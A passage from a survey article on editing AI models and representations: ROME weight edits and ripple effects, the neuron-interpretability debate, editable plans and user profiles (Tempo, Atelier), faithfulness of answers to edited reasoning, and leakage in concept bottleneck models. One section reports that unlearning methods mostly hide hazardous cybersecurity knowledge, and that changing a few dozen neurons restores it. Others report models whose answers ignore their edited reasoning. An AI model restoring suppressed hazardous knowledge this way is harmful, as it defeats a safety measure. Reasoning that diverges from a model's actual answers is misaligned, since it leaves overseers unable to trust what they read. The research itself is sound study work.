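Huang and colleagues classify eleven interfaces, only three of which were for lay users. Two of those three only display the personality traits a chatbot is likely to show, so only TalkTuner lets lay users change anything. Most of the other eight serve researchers and safety auditors. The eleven are examples, not a complete survey, and GAN Paint could arguably count as a lay tool, since anyone can use a paintbrush.

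The researchers also imagine a tool for auditing hiring software. A reviewer would compare two CVs that differ only in the name of the university, swap the university concept between the two sets of activations, and see whether the candidates' ratings changed. This would test whether the software's stated reason, such as "limited leadership potential", was the real one. Nobody has built the tool, and it would depend on methods the same paper describes as unreliable.

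### Rewriting a stored fact

Steering lasts only as long as someone applies it, so researchers edit a model's weights to change its answer permanently. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published an influential early method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one layer of a language model as a lookup table. The words "Eiffel Tower" produce a list of activations, k, which serves as a key. The layer's weights, W, turn the key into a value, Wk, that leads later layers to produce "Paris".

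To move the tower to Rome, the method searches for a value, v, that would lead to "Rome", then changes the weights so that the same key produces it. Without a correction that ROME includes to protect other keys, the new weights are

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ/(k·k)

This formula also shows how an edit can affect other facts. For any other key, q, the output moves in the same direction, by (k·q)/(k·k) times as much. If the key for the Eiffel Tower is (2, 1) and the key for the Louvre is (1, 0), the output for the Louvre moves by 2/5, or 40%, as much, and the model may become more likely to place the Louvre in Rome too. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) traces unwanted side effects mainly to correlations of this kind inside the model, which may not match what people regard as related.

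An edit may also fail to change facts that should change. A question about which famous tower stands in Rome starts from the key for "Rome", which the edit wasn't designed to change. The model may then place the tower in Rome when the question names the tower, but not when it names the city.

### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark, RippleEdits, with about 5,000 edits and questions about their consequences. It found that the leading methods often failed to update related facts. Suppose an edit gives a man called Tom a new sister, Ada. The benchmark has six kinds of test, and *SUIT* (2025) reports these scores for 100 edits about well-known people and things:

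| What the model should now get right | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's brother is Tom | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| Tom's sister is a doctor, if Ada is one | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| The sister of the founder of Tom's company is Ada | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same man under another name also has a sister called Ada | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Tom's other sister is still his sister | 7% | 100% | 100% |
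| Tom's birthplace is the same as before | 22% | 60% | 50% |

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, can change many facts at once. The later methods AlphaEdit and SUIT try to limit the effect on other knowledge. They do much better at preserving what the model knows about Tom's other sister, but none of the three methods reliably updates the logical consequences of a change.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that the scores cover only edits that first pass a check on the new fact itself. In its tests, between 18 and 99 edits passed, depending on the model and method. This makes the scores less comparable, because a method that fails on the hard edits may be scored only on the easy ones.

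Several remedies also edit the related facts. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to work out what an edit implies, such as that a sister's brother is also her sibling, and updates each linked fact in turn. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) changes a fact together with others on the same chain of reasoning while holding unrelated neighbours fixed. On 200 sets of questions that required two to four steps, its method scored a relative 9.4% higher than the next-best method. The advantage grew from 6.3% for two steps to 15.8% for four.

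That test supplied every method with the facts to change and the facts to preserve. It also counted a success whenever the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if the model would have written something else. In practice, somebody has to know the consequences of an edit before a program can update them, and people who correct a single error seldom have a list of them.

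Putting a new fact in the prompt may work better than changing the weights. A survey, *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that methods that change the weights scored below 50% on RippleEdits, while methods that put the new fact in the prompt did better. If the prompt contains the sentence "Tom's sister is Ada", the model can use its general ability to reason from text. A person can also read and delete that sentence, which is much harder to do with a change spread over a table of weights.

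### The argument over single neurons

All these techniques would be simpler if each neuron had one recognisable job, because people could then read and edit neurons directly. Early researchers hoped for this but kept finding neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding and used sparse autoencoders instead.

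In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that this was largely a mistake. The most famous example had been a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says that it detects a V shape, which both have. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a later revision clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature.

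Cammarata also thinks that neurons branch out into related concepts as they learn. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron combined two unrelated things.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The audit treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The figures also depend on how many weak activations the auditor includes and what counts as "one thing".

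Headlines often compared the 90% with 1.7%, the share of neurons that Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret in 2023. As thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, the two figures aren't comparable. The 1.7% came from a different model, GPT-2 XL. A fairer comparison is Cammarata's new audit of 500 randomly chosen neurons from that model, about 70% of which had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. That is still a very large increase, though looser criteria may account for some of it.

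*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation was as concentrated in a few neurons as in a few autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's follow-up to Cammarata's essay, found that removing the weakest 92.2% of a model's neuron activations raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

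Telling relevant text from random text is a fairly easy test. The 73% figure is more useful for judging edits, because it implies that a good description still misses part of what a neuron does. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons combine unrelated concepts.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron adds "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output has a single meaning, but silencing it to make the model forget the password tool might also damage its knowledge of who wrote the Gospel.

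Critics doubt that findings like these amount to an understanding of whole networks. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose. Nanda also worries that a neuron's role could change when others are active, so that a neuron for pointed objects could have a quite different role in combination with one for socks. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, quotes an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still states that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context.

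Part of the disagreement may come from looking at different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition in the neurons but some in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its results. Probes and steering usually work on the residual stream, so interpretable neurons wouldn't make those edits cleaner. Editing neurons may be a practical alternative, since Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that steering models with single neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

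Removing a fact is harder. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Inc. Russia reports that 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones on most of the questions they had once answered correctly. Changing a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons restored some of the knowledge that standard tests had suggested was almost gone.

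## Plans, intentions and user profiles written in plain language

People and language models can both read and write ordinary text, unlike activations and weights. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Systems Treat Intent* that earlier programs could recognise only requests that fitted a predefined set of plans or actions. People can now state goals that fit no such set, without anyone having to design or learn a special language first. This has made ordinary text a very common shared representation.

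Plain language is less precise than a line in a Wrangler script. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to make a photograph "more dramatic", which might call for more contrast, different lighting or a change to one corner of the picture. Even when the words are clear, a language model's answer also depends on its training and the rest of its prompt, so it may not follow from those words.

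### Editable plans and assumptions

Someone who asks a chatbot to analyse a table rarely specifies everything, so the chatbot must make assumptions, for instance about what an empty cell means. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. Its replies averaged 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation. Participants used 36 of their 301 prompts to correct an assumption, which they often had to work out from the code.

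The researchers then built two tools on GPT-4 Turbo that show the assumptions as editable text. Phasewise lists the relevant columns for the whole job with its assumptions about each, then writes a plan in plain sentences, then the code. Stepwise takes one subgoal at a time and shows a few assumptions and the code for each. In both, people can change, add or delete lines before the model writes the next part.

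Suppose a Phasewise user asks for the five highest-rated Nivea products in a shop's catalogue, and the model leaves out products sold under Nivea's sub-brands. The user can correct this before any code is generated by writing "include every brand whose name contains Nivea" beside the brand column.

Eighteen experienced analysts used both tools and a chat version. The researchers had chosen six tasks that the model failed every time without help, in ten trial runs on each system. Each system was used for 36 attempts, with these results:

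| | Chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.1 | 11.0 | 9.8 |
| Hints needed about remaining errors | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Tasks not completed | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The differences in time and hints were not significant, and there were too few failures to compare. Participants felt significantly more in control with the editable tools, and found it easier to check the work and fix mistakes. However, the chat version also lacked editable code and a side panel for questions, so the editable assumptions may not be the only reason for these differences.

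Both tools regenerate their work from top to bottom, which causes problems when users edit in a different order. If a user repairs a line of code and then changes an assumption above it, the tool regenerates the code without the repair, though the old version stays available in another tab. If the user changes only the code, assumptions that no longer apply stay on the screen. Some participants avoided edits for these reasons. One wanted the tool to highlight whatever an edit had made invalid instead of replacing it all.

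People also want to correct a plan while an agent is carrying it out. In *Inkitiate* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a participant testing an early prototype got pictures of the wrong cat breeds and wanted to see how the agent had interpreted her request while there was still time to stop it. The paper also describes ResearStudio, a system that lets users pause a research task, edit the plan and resume.

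### Turning a request into lasting controls

A plan sets out how to do something, while an intention concerns what the person wants. Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 papers on AI systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design. They classified how each system treats intent by six features:

- how specific the intent is;
- what it leaves open;
- how long the system keeps it;
- whether the person states it or the system infers it;
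- who shapes it;
- how firmly the person is committed to it.

The second feature affects what a system should do about missing details. Someone who orders a poster may not care about the font, so any sensible default will do. Someone who has a font in mind but forgot to mention it needs a chance to confirm or correct the system's guess. Someone else may have no preference until they see examples.

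Ram and colleagues found that systems often infer what people want but rarely record it in a lasting description that people can inspect and revise. Users therefore have to correct outputs one by one instead of correcting the interpretation behind them. Almost no systems distinguish a passing idea from a firm decision. Few record who contributed what, so a user may later mistake the system's suggestion for their own idea. The review excluded tools for analysis and monitoring, so its findings may not apply to them.

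Amin and colleagues' image editor, Atelier, turns a written request into controls that the user can keep using. When a user types "make the leaves pop", a language model uses the picture to select suitable operations from a fixed list. A second call to the model sets their starting values. The user then gets two sliders, "Leaf contrast" and "Crisp detail", which stay on the canvas and can be connected to other images.

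Each slider can control several ordinary settings. In the paper's example, moving "Leaf contrast" from 100 to 128 changes the settings underneath as follows:

| Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 20 | 49 |
| Whites | 8 | 41 |
| Blacks | −12 | −44 |

The user can open the slider and adjust any of these settings. After that, the main slider no longer changes the adjusted setting, so it can't undo the correction. The model interprets the vague phrase once, and ordinary software then applies the numbers exactly.

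Twelve people with image-editing experience edited one photograph with these generated controls and another with the same editor's manual controls. Eleven preferred the generated controls overall. They spent about the same time on each photograph but made 26 adjustments per minute themselves with the generated controls, compared with 11 with the manual ones, so they weren't simply accepting what the model proposed.

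Yet the image editors felt significantly less in control with the generated sliders, whereas the data analysts had felt more in control with editable assumptions. This is probably because the analysts compared their tool with a chatbot whose work they couldn't edit directly, while the image editors compared theirs with familiar sliders they chose themselves. Some image editors also couldn't tell why Atelier had proposed particular controls. One said he got "a little hooked" on its suggestions and used his brain less.

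### A profile of what someone is trying to do

A user profile can influence every later request. TalkTuner's profile consisted of four attributes read from a chatbot's activations, but a profile written in sentences can describe almost anything about a person, including their life goals.

Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, present Tempo, which infers such goals from screenshots of someone's computer. The person first answers twelve questions about their roles, routines and priorities. A language model then describes the screenshots and groups what it finds into four levels. Shortened examples from the first author's own profile are:

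| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Operation | Browsing search results for classical music |
| Action | Watching classical music performances |
| Activity | Managing homesickness through music, food, news and family messages |
| Striving (a long-term goal) | Preserving cultural identity and family ties while living abroad |

People can rewrite a goal or activity, move an activity to another goal, merge entries, or remove them. For example, Tempo had filed messages about research paperwork under the activity "community engagement" and treated them as evidence that the first author wanted to build a professional network. When the author removed that activity, Tempo moved the messages to a research activity and merged two of the goals.

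After a week, fourteen people had enough data to evaluate. Participants rated 80% of Tempo's goals positively for accuracy, compared with 79% for a version without the twelve answers and 79% for one without either the answers or the intermediate levels. Neither addition made the goals noticeably more accurate, but the answers helped Tempo distinguish people's priorities from things they merely happened to do, and the levels produced a more representative set of goals.

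The levels also made the profile easier to edit. When participants could trace a goal through its activities and actions, 93% found the system transparent enough, compared with 43% when they saw each goal beside raw screenshots. But the two displays contained different goals, which may have affected the ratings.

Being able to rewrite a goal didn't always help participants. Some could tell that a goal was wrong but didn't know what their real goal was, and wanted alternatives to choose from. Several others accepted goals without checking the evidence because they found the goals validating, so a profile that a user has approved may be flattering but inaccurate.

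### Does the answer follow the edited text?

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Breaking the Chain*. They had 12 open models write an intermediate text, such as a checklist, before answering. They chose tasks in which the text fully determines the answer. Suppose a model marks a chemistry answer against three items worth 3, 2 and 1 points and ticks them all. The grade should be 6. If someone unticks the second item, the grade should fall to 4.

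The researchers edited the text, asked the model to answer again, and calculated

gap = share of answers that matched the text before the edit − share that matched both before and after

The average gap was about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks, and smaller on the fourth. Two of the largest models produced these results:

| | Llama 70B, before | Llama 70B, both | Qwen 235B, before | Qwen 235B, both |
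|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 70% | 64% | 83% | 70% |
| Checking facts | 81% | 59% | 45% | 10% |
| Checking claims against tables | 47% | 35% | 66% | 56% |
| Tracing computer code | 60% | 43% | 74% | 16% |

Greater ability sometimes made models less responsive to edits. On the code task, the gap grew from 13 points for the smallest Qwen model to 58 for the largest, apparently because the stronger models worked out the result from the code and bypassed the edited trace. This is partly sensible, since many of the edits deliberately introduced errors. But models generally followed corrections even less often than they followed errors, which is the opposite of what a user needs. (Part of the difference may arise because the researchers could test corrections only on cases the model had got wrong, which were probably harder.)

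Telling models to trust the edited text had mixed effects. With the strongest wording, the share of a smaller Qwen model's answers that matched both times rose from 52% to 63% for grading but fell from 31% to 21% for fact-checking. Training the model to follow edits raised the grading figure to 73% but didn't help with fact-checking.

The most effective remedy was to have a separate program work out the answer, so that the model only had to copy the edited text into a request to that program. In most cases, the gap then fell below three points. This restores much of Wrangler's reliability, but it works only when the last step follows a fixed rule. The Qwen models also ran with their built-in reasoning switched off, so newer models that reason at length may behave differently.

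*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 open models of that kind by inserting a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. By the paper's measure, 49.7% of cases were unfaithful. Most failures involved contradictions, such as reasoning that supported one answer followed by a different answer with no explanation. The measure also penalises a model that openly rejects the planted error and keeps its original answer, which is often what a user would want. The 49.7% is therefore not the share of edits that models ignored.

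The share of faithful cases depended heavily on the task. It was 70% for legal questions but only 24% for writing code. Han and colleagues couldn't reliably run the same test on closed models, many of which have safeguards against altered reasoning. When they put the argument into the conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had said.

Recognising edits as tampering is probably not why models resist them. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that reasoning models were only slightly able to detect changes to reasoning, and were no better at detecting them in their own than in another model's.

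A more likely problem is that one edit leaves the old information in other places. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes agents that had to decide whether to move a file, which was locked in one version of the task and unlocked in the other. The paper reports that changing a statement in an agent's reasoning shifted its internal representation of the file's state. But across tests of two small models, the edit changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair of cases. The agent had already written its plan, and the edit left the rest of its reasoning in place.

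In another experiment, *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) changed the activations behind a written step instead of its words. It found that the more capable of two models relied on its written steps more consistently, while the weaker model's steps stopped affecting its answers as the tasks got harder. A model can bypass its written steps only if it has another way to reach the answer, which may explain why the code results seem to conflict with this finding. Two models are too few to establish a general trend.

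*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 attempts by programming agents to fix software, across four models and eight variations of a plan. The agents solved more problems when they were given a standard plan, and periodic reminders made them depart from it less. They did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, so a person who edits an agent's plan can also make its work worse.

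### Edited profiles and old records

An edited profile may conflict with the records it came from. Suppose Tempo infers from screenshots that someone wants to move to a cheaper city, and the person changes this to "trying to build a stable home for a growing family". The screenshots still exist, so the model may draw the same conclusion from them again.

Tempo gives priority to the person's edit. It marks the new wording as user-edited and instructs the model to follow it in later inferences. The surrounding program also blocks any automatic update that would rename, merge or delete the entry. If the person removes a goal, Tempo keeps the activities beneath it and sorts them again.

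These rules guarantee that the edited sentence survives, but not that the model will use it correctly when it interprets new screenshots. In the fact-checking experiment, models often gave answers that fitted the original evidence instead of the edited checklist, even when prompted to trust the checklist. Tempo could also infer a deleted goal again in different words, because the activities that suggested it are still there. Sapkota and colleagues haven't tested whether edits improve later inferences, because participants edited their profiles in a single session at the end of the week.

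Protecting edits can also keep a profile out of date. After someone has moved house, their profile may still list a goal about moving that the program isn't allowed to change. Sapkota and colleagues suggest that future systems point out when new behaviour no longer fits a goal, and ask people to review old goals. Tempo users can also remove the conflicting evidence by deleting the screenshots behind an entry. But they would have to find the right screenshots, and the median participant had about 1,500 after a week.

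## What editability costs in task performance

A system can lose accuracy even before anyone edits it, because its decisions rely on a description that leaves things out. Tempo, for example, condenses about 1,500 screenshots into a few goals that a person can read and edit. An assistant that worked only from those goals would lose everything else in the screenshots. Editing can also hurt performance. In the earlier examples, hand edits to CoExplain's trees lowered accuracy on the AI's original data by 19 percentage points, and interactive translation took longer per sentence than post-editing.

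### Missing features

Suppose a model has to decide whether a photograph shows a bird of a made-up species. The answer is yes if the bird has at least two of three features: red wings, a hooked beak and a long tail. Each feature appears in half the photographs, independently of the others. A model that detects all three features can always answer correctly.

Now suppose the representation names only the wings and the beak. If the bird has both features the answer is yes, and if it has neither the answer is no. But half the birds have exactly one of the two, and for these the answer depends on the tail, so the model can only guess. Its best possible accuracy is

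0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%

A bottleneck needn't cost anything if its concepts contain everything in the input that bears on the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, expresses this condition as

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

The left side measures how much information the input X adds about the answer Y once the concepts C are known. In the bird example it is half a bit, because the concepts leave two equally likely answers half the time and determine the answer the rest of the time.

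Even a model that meets this condition may lose accuracy because it identifies the concepts incorrectly or combines them with too simple a rule. A weighted sum, for instance, can express "at least two of three" but not "exactly one of two".

### Leakage

Training rewards right answers, so a model may find a way to pass on the missing feature. Suppose it hides the tail in the score for red wings:

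| Score for "red wings" | Long tail | Short tail |
|---|---|---|
| Red wings | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Other wings | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A person who reads anything above 0.5 as "yes" will always get the correct wing colour. The second part of the model can also infer the tail from the same number, so accuracy returns to 100%. This is called leakage, because the score carries information about more than the concept it is named after.

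When someone overwrites the score with a plain 1 or 0, the information about the tail is lost. The model will probably respond to 1 as it would to 0.9, and to 0 as it would to 0.1. It then treats every red-winged bird as long-tailed and every other bird as short-tailed. If a person enters the true wing colour for every photograph, accuracy drops from 100% to 75%.

Correcting a real mistake can also make a correct answer wrong. Suppose a bird has a hooked beak, a long tail and brown wings, but the model misreads the wings as red, with a score of 0.9, and correctly answers yes. A person sees that the wings are brown and changes the score to 0. The model then treats the tail as short too, counts only the beak, and answers no.

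### Side channels

Designers can instead give the model an extra, explicitly unnamed number that goes straight from the photograph to the part that computes the answer. If this number carries the information about the tail, accuracy is again 100%, and correcting the entry for the wings no longer erases any information. But if the model misreads the tail, nobody can correct the mistake, because no entry is called "tail".

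This comparison of the designs assumes that the model misreads each feature independently 10% of the time. The last column gives the accuracy after a person enters the true value of every named feature.

| Design | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| All three features named | 86% | 100% |
| Two named, nothing hidden | 70% | 75% |
| Two named, tail hidden in the wing score | 86% | 75% |
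| Two named, tail in a side channel | 86% | 95% |

Three of the designs are equally accurate without correction, but their accuracy differs widely after it. The side channel does well here only because it carries nothing but the tail. If it carried all three features, the model could ignore the named scores, and correcting them would then have no effect on its output.

### How large the loss has been

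In 2020, *Concept Bottleneck Models* reported accuracy competitive with ordinary networks on both knee X-rays and bird photographs. According to *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), all training photographs of a bird species share the same 112 concept labels. This favours concept bottleneck models, because the labels nearly identify the species. The X-ray labels describe individual images, and two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different labels.

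*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) later tested what happens when the concept list is incomplete. It used the bird photographs and 37,322 pictures of 50 kinds of animal. The bird list was cut from 112 concepts to 22, and the animal list from 85 to nine.

| Accuracy | Birds, full list | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, full list | Animals, 9 concepts |
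|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Linear rule given the true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

With the full lists, the bottleneck cost almost nothing. With the short lists, it cost 17 percentage points for birds and 24 for animals.

The last row helps to separate the causes. For animals, even the true values of the nine concepts supported an accuracy of only 76.2%, well below the ordinary network's, so the list itself was inadequate. For birds, the true values supported 84.9%, so much of the bottleneck's shortfall came from misreading concepts. (The comparison flatters the bird list, since a label that applies to the whole species may describe a part of the bird that the photograph doesn't show.)

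A full list of concepts doesn't always prevent a loss of accuracy. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026), a stronger ordinary network identified 81.7% of the birds, while a bottleneck with all 112 concepts and one linear rule identified 68.6%. Replacing the linear rule with a small neural network raised this only to 70.4%, so the main cause of the loss is more likely to be misread concepts than the rule.

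### Three ways to recover accuracy

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced each concept's single score with a list of numbers. For every image, the model computes one list for "present", c⁺, and another for "absent", c⁻. It mixes them according to the concept's probability, p:

c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

Suppose c⁺ is (3, 1), c⁻ is (0, 2) and p is 0.1. The mixture is (0.3, 1.9), and a person who says the concept is present changes it to (3, 1). Both lists come from the image, so both can carry other details, such as tail length, which can survive the correction. Training also replaces a random quarter of the predicted probabilities with the true values, which teaches the model to respond to corrections.

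Concept embedding models were up to 45 percentage points more accurate than ordinary concept bottleneck models on an artificial task called Dot. The task is to decide whether two arrows point the same way, but each of the two concepts only compares one arrow with a separate reference arrow, so the concepts leave out much of the information the task requires. On photographs of celebrities, with six concepts and 256 classes, concept embedding models were also about five points more accurate than a network trained without concepts.

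Models with a large side channel were also accurate, but neither right nor wrong corrections to their concepts had much effect, as one would expect if their predictions depended little on the named concepts.

The concept embeddings contained much more information than the concepts they were named for. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a model on a quarter of the bird concepts, a simple classifier could predict the other three-quarters from its embeddings with 94.3% accuracy. They regard this as a sign of a good representation. It also means that a user who sees only the probabilities sees a small part of the information available to the model.

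De Santis and colleagues kept the concepts as single scores but gave the model several rules for combining them. A second network, the selector, picks a rule based on the image. In the made-up bird example, one rule could give "yes" for long-tailed birds if either named feature is present, and the other could give "yes" for short-tailed birds only if both are. People can read both rules, and together they give the right answer for every bird in the example.

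With a shortened list of animal concepts, accuracy was 74.2% with one linear rule and 97.3% with two, close to an ordinary network's 97.6%. With a shortened list of bird concepts, accuracy rose from 54.6% with one rule to 69.1% with five, still far below the network's 81.3%.

The extra information must have come through the selector. A small neural network given the same animal concepts reached only 74.5%, so a better single rule would hardly have helped. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the selector is a black box, so a person can read each rule but can't see why the model chose it. The missing feature may enter through that choice.

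Marcou and colleagues added a side channel of 20 unnamed variables to the stochastic models that pass a correction on to related concepts. Their model also learns how the named concepts vary with the unnamed variables, so correcting a concept can update the side channel. This wouldn't help with the made-up birds, whose features are independent, but it could help with real birds, whose features often go together.

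The model reached 68.2% accuracy with the 22 bird concepts and 91.8% with the nine animal concepts, much better than the yes-or-no bottleneck and close to or above the ordinary network. After a program corrected all 22 bird concepts, accuracy passed 90%, higher than a linear rule could achieve from the true concepts alone, so both the corrections and the unnamed variables contributed.

The training method matters more as the side channel grows. With 500 unnamed variables and standard training, correcting concepts left accuracy almost unchanged. When training also penalised wrong answers given after all the concepts had been corrected, the larger model responded to corrections about as well as the smaller one.

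### The dispute over leakage

Most researchers who study concept bottleneck models regard leakage as a fault. They argue that it makes the effects of corrections unpredictable and stops users from reconstructing how a model reached its answer. Some also warn that leaked information may include accidental patterns that fail on new data.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives an extreme example in which a model must tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "4" and "5", though the data contain neither digit. The concepts are useless here, so if their scores predict the answer, the scores must carry other information. The paper recommends using this leakage as a diagnostic. If a model does better with graded scores than with yes-or-no values, the concepts may be wrong for the task, and its developers should look for new ones.

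Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is often impractical. Concept lists are expensive to make, and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model without leakage then has to be inaccurate, and since its list is incomplete, it can't fully explain the right answer either. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes accepting "benign" leakage, which meets two conditions:

- the unnamed part of the representation holds everything relevant that the concepts leave out (sufficiency);
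- what the model knows about each concept sits in the part that a correction changes (localisation).

The made-up side channel would meet both conditions if it read the tail perfectly and carried nothing else. The code hidden in the wing score is not benign leakage, because correcting the score destroys the code.

Espinosa Zarlenga encourages benign leakage by penalising errors that remain after all the concepts have been corrected, a method that Marcou and colleagues later adapted. One bird model with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. It detected the named concepts nearly as well as the model without leakage and gained more from corrections.

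Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as when the model without leakage was trained twice from different starting points (4.5). Without the penalty, they shared only two. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore asks why people should call one model interpretable and not the other.

The comparison shows that the leaky model uses its named concepts sensibly, but not that they explain most of its answers. Hundreds of small weights can add up, and the 26-point gain in accuracy must have come from something other than the plain values of the 22 concepts. A user who wants accurate predictions and a chance to correct them should probably prefer the leaky model, but one who needs to know all the grounds for a decision, such as a judge, has good reason to object to it.

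Espinosa Zarlenga takes the worry about accidental patterns seriously but treats it as a general problem of neural networks. That is true, but people may be less likely to suspect such patterns when a model displays sensible concepts.

### When corrections do harm along the way

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga and four other researchers, October 2026) proves that true corrections can increase a model's error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

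Correcting a concept score can make the model's answer wrong, because the rest of the model may have adapted to mistakes in those scores. Suppose glare makes the wing detector give the wrong colour, and a side channel records the glare. The model can learn to reverse the wing score whenever there is glare, and its answers will be right. If a person then corrects the wing score, the model will still reverse it and answer incorrectly.

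Penalising errors after full correction doesn't solve this, because people rarely check every concept. The researchers therefore added a second penalty, which applies during training whenever correcting one more concept makes the answer worse. They tested it on the bird photographs with 80 lists of 50 concepts. For each model, a program corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and recorded whether the average error ever rose above its starting level.

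| | Standard training | Full-correction penalty | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before correction | 77.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Change in error after all corrections | +0.0198 | −0.0019 | (not given) |
| Largest rise in error along the way | (not given) | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders that passed through a harmful point | (not given) | 91.2% | 51.4% |

With only the full-correction penalty, nine in ten correction orders made the model worse at some point, even though correcting everything helped on average. With the second penalty added, about half the orders still made the model worse at some point, but by much less. Neither penalty reduced accuracy before correction, so this kind of editability came with almost no loss in task performance. Someone comparing the models on accuracy alone would have had no reason to prefer one.

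Harm was more common when the concept list left out more of what mattered, which is consistent with the made-up example. The corrections came from the data set's labels and were applied in random order. A person would choose which concepts to check and would sometimes be wrong, so the figures don't show how often real users would encounter harm.

### Three measures of accuracy

"Accuracy" can mean how often the model is right by itself, how often it is right after correction, or how often a person using the model makes the right decision. A design can do well on one of these and badly on another.

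Skirzyński and colleagues compared designs on pictures of fictional robots, which belong to one of two types depending on their body parts. An ordinary network identified the type correctly 88% of the time. The table shows bottleneck models whose lists included every relevant concept. A program corrected either at most one uncertain concept per robot or all of them. It took the corrections from the true values or from a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time. The energy-based model learns to detect concepts and predict the answer together.

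| Accuracy | No correction | One, true value | All, true values | One, expert | All, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| Concept embedding | 84.2% | 87.8% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 84.6% |
| Energy-based | 87.3% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 84.4% | 85.4% |

The energy-based model performed best of the three without corrections, but the standard bottleneck performed best after any of the corrections. When the imperfect expert made the corrections, the standard bottleneck did worse with every concept corrected than with just one, probably because the expert also changed scores that had been right.

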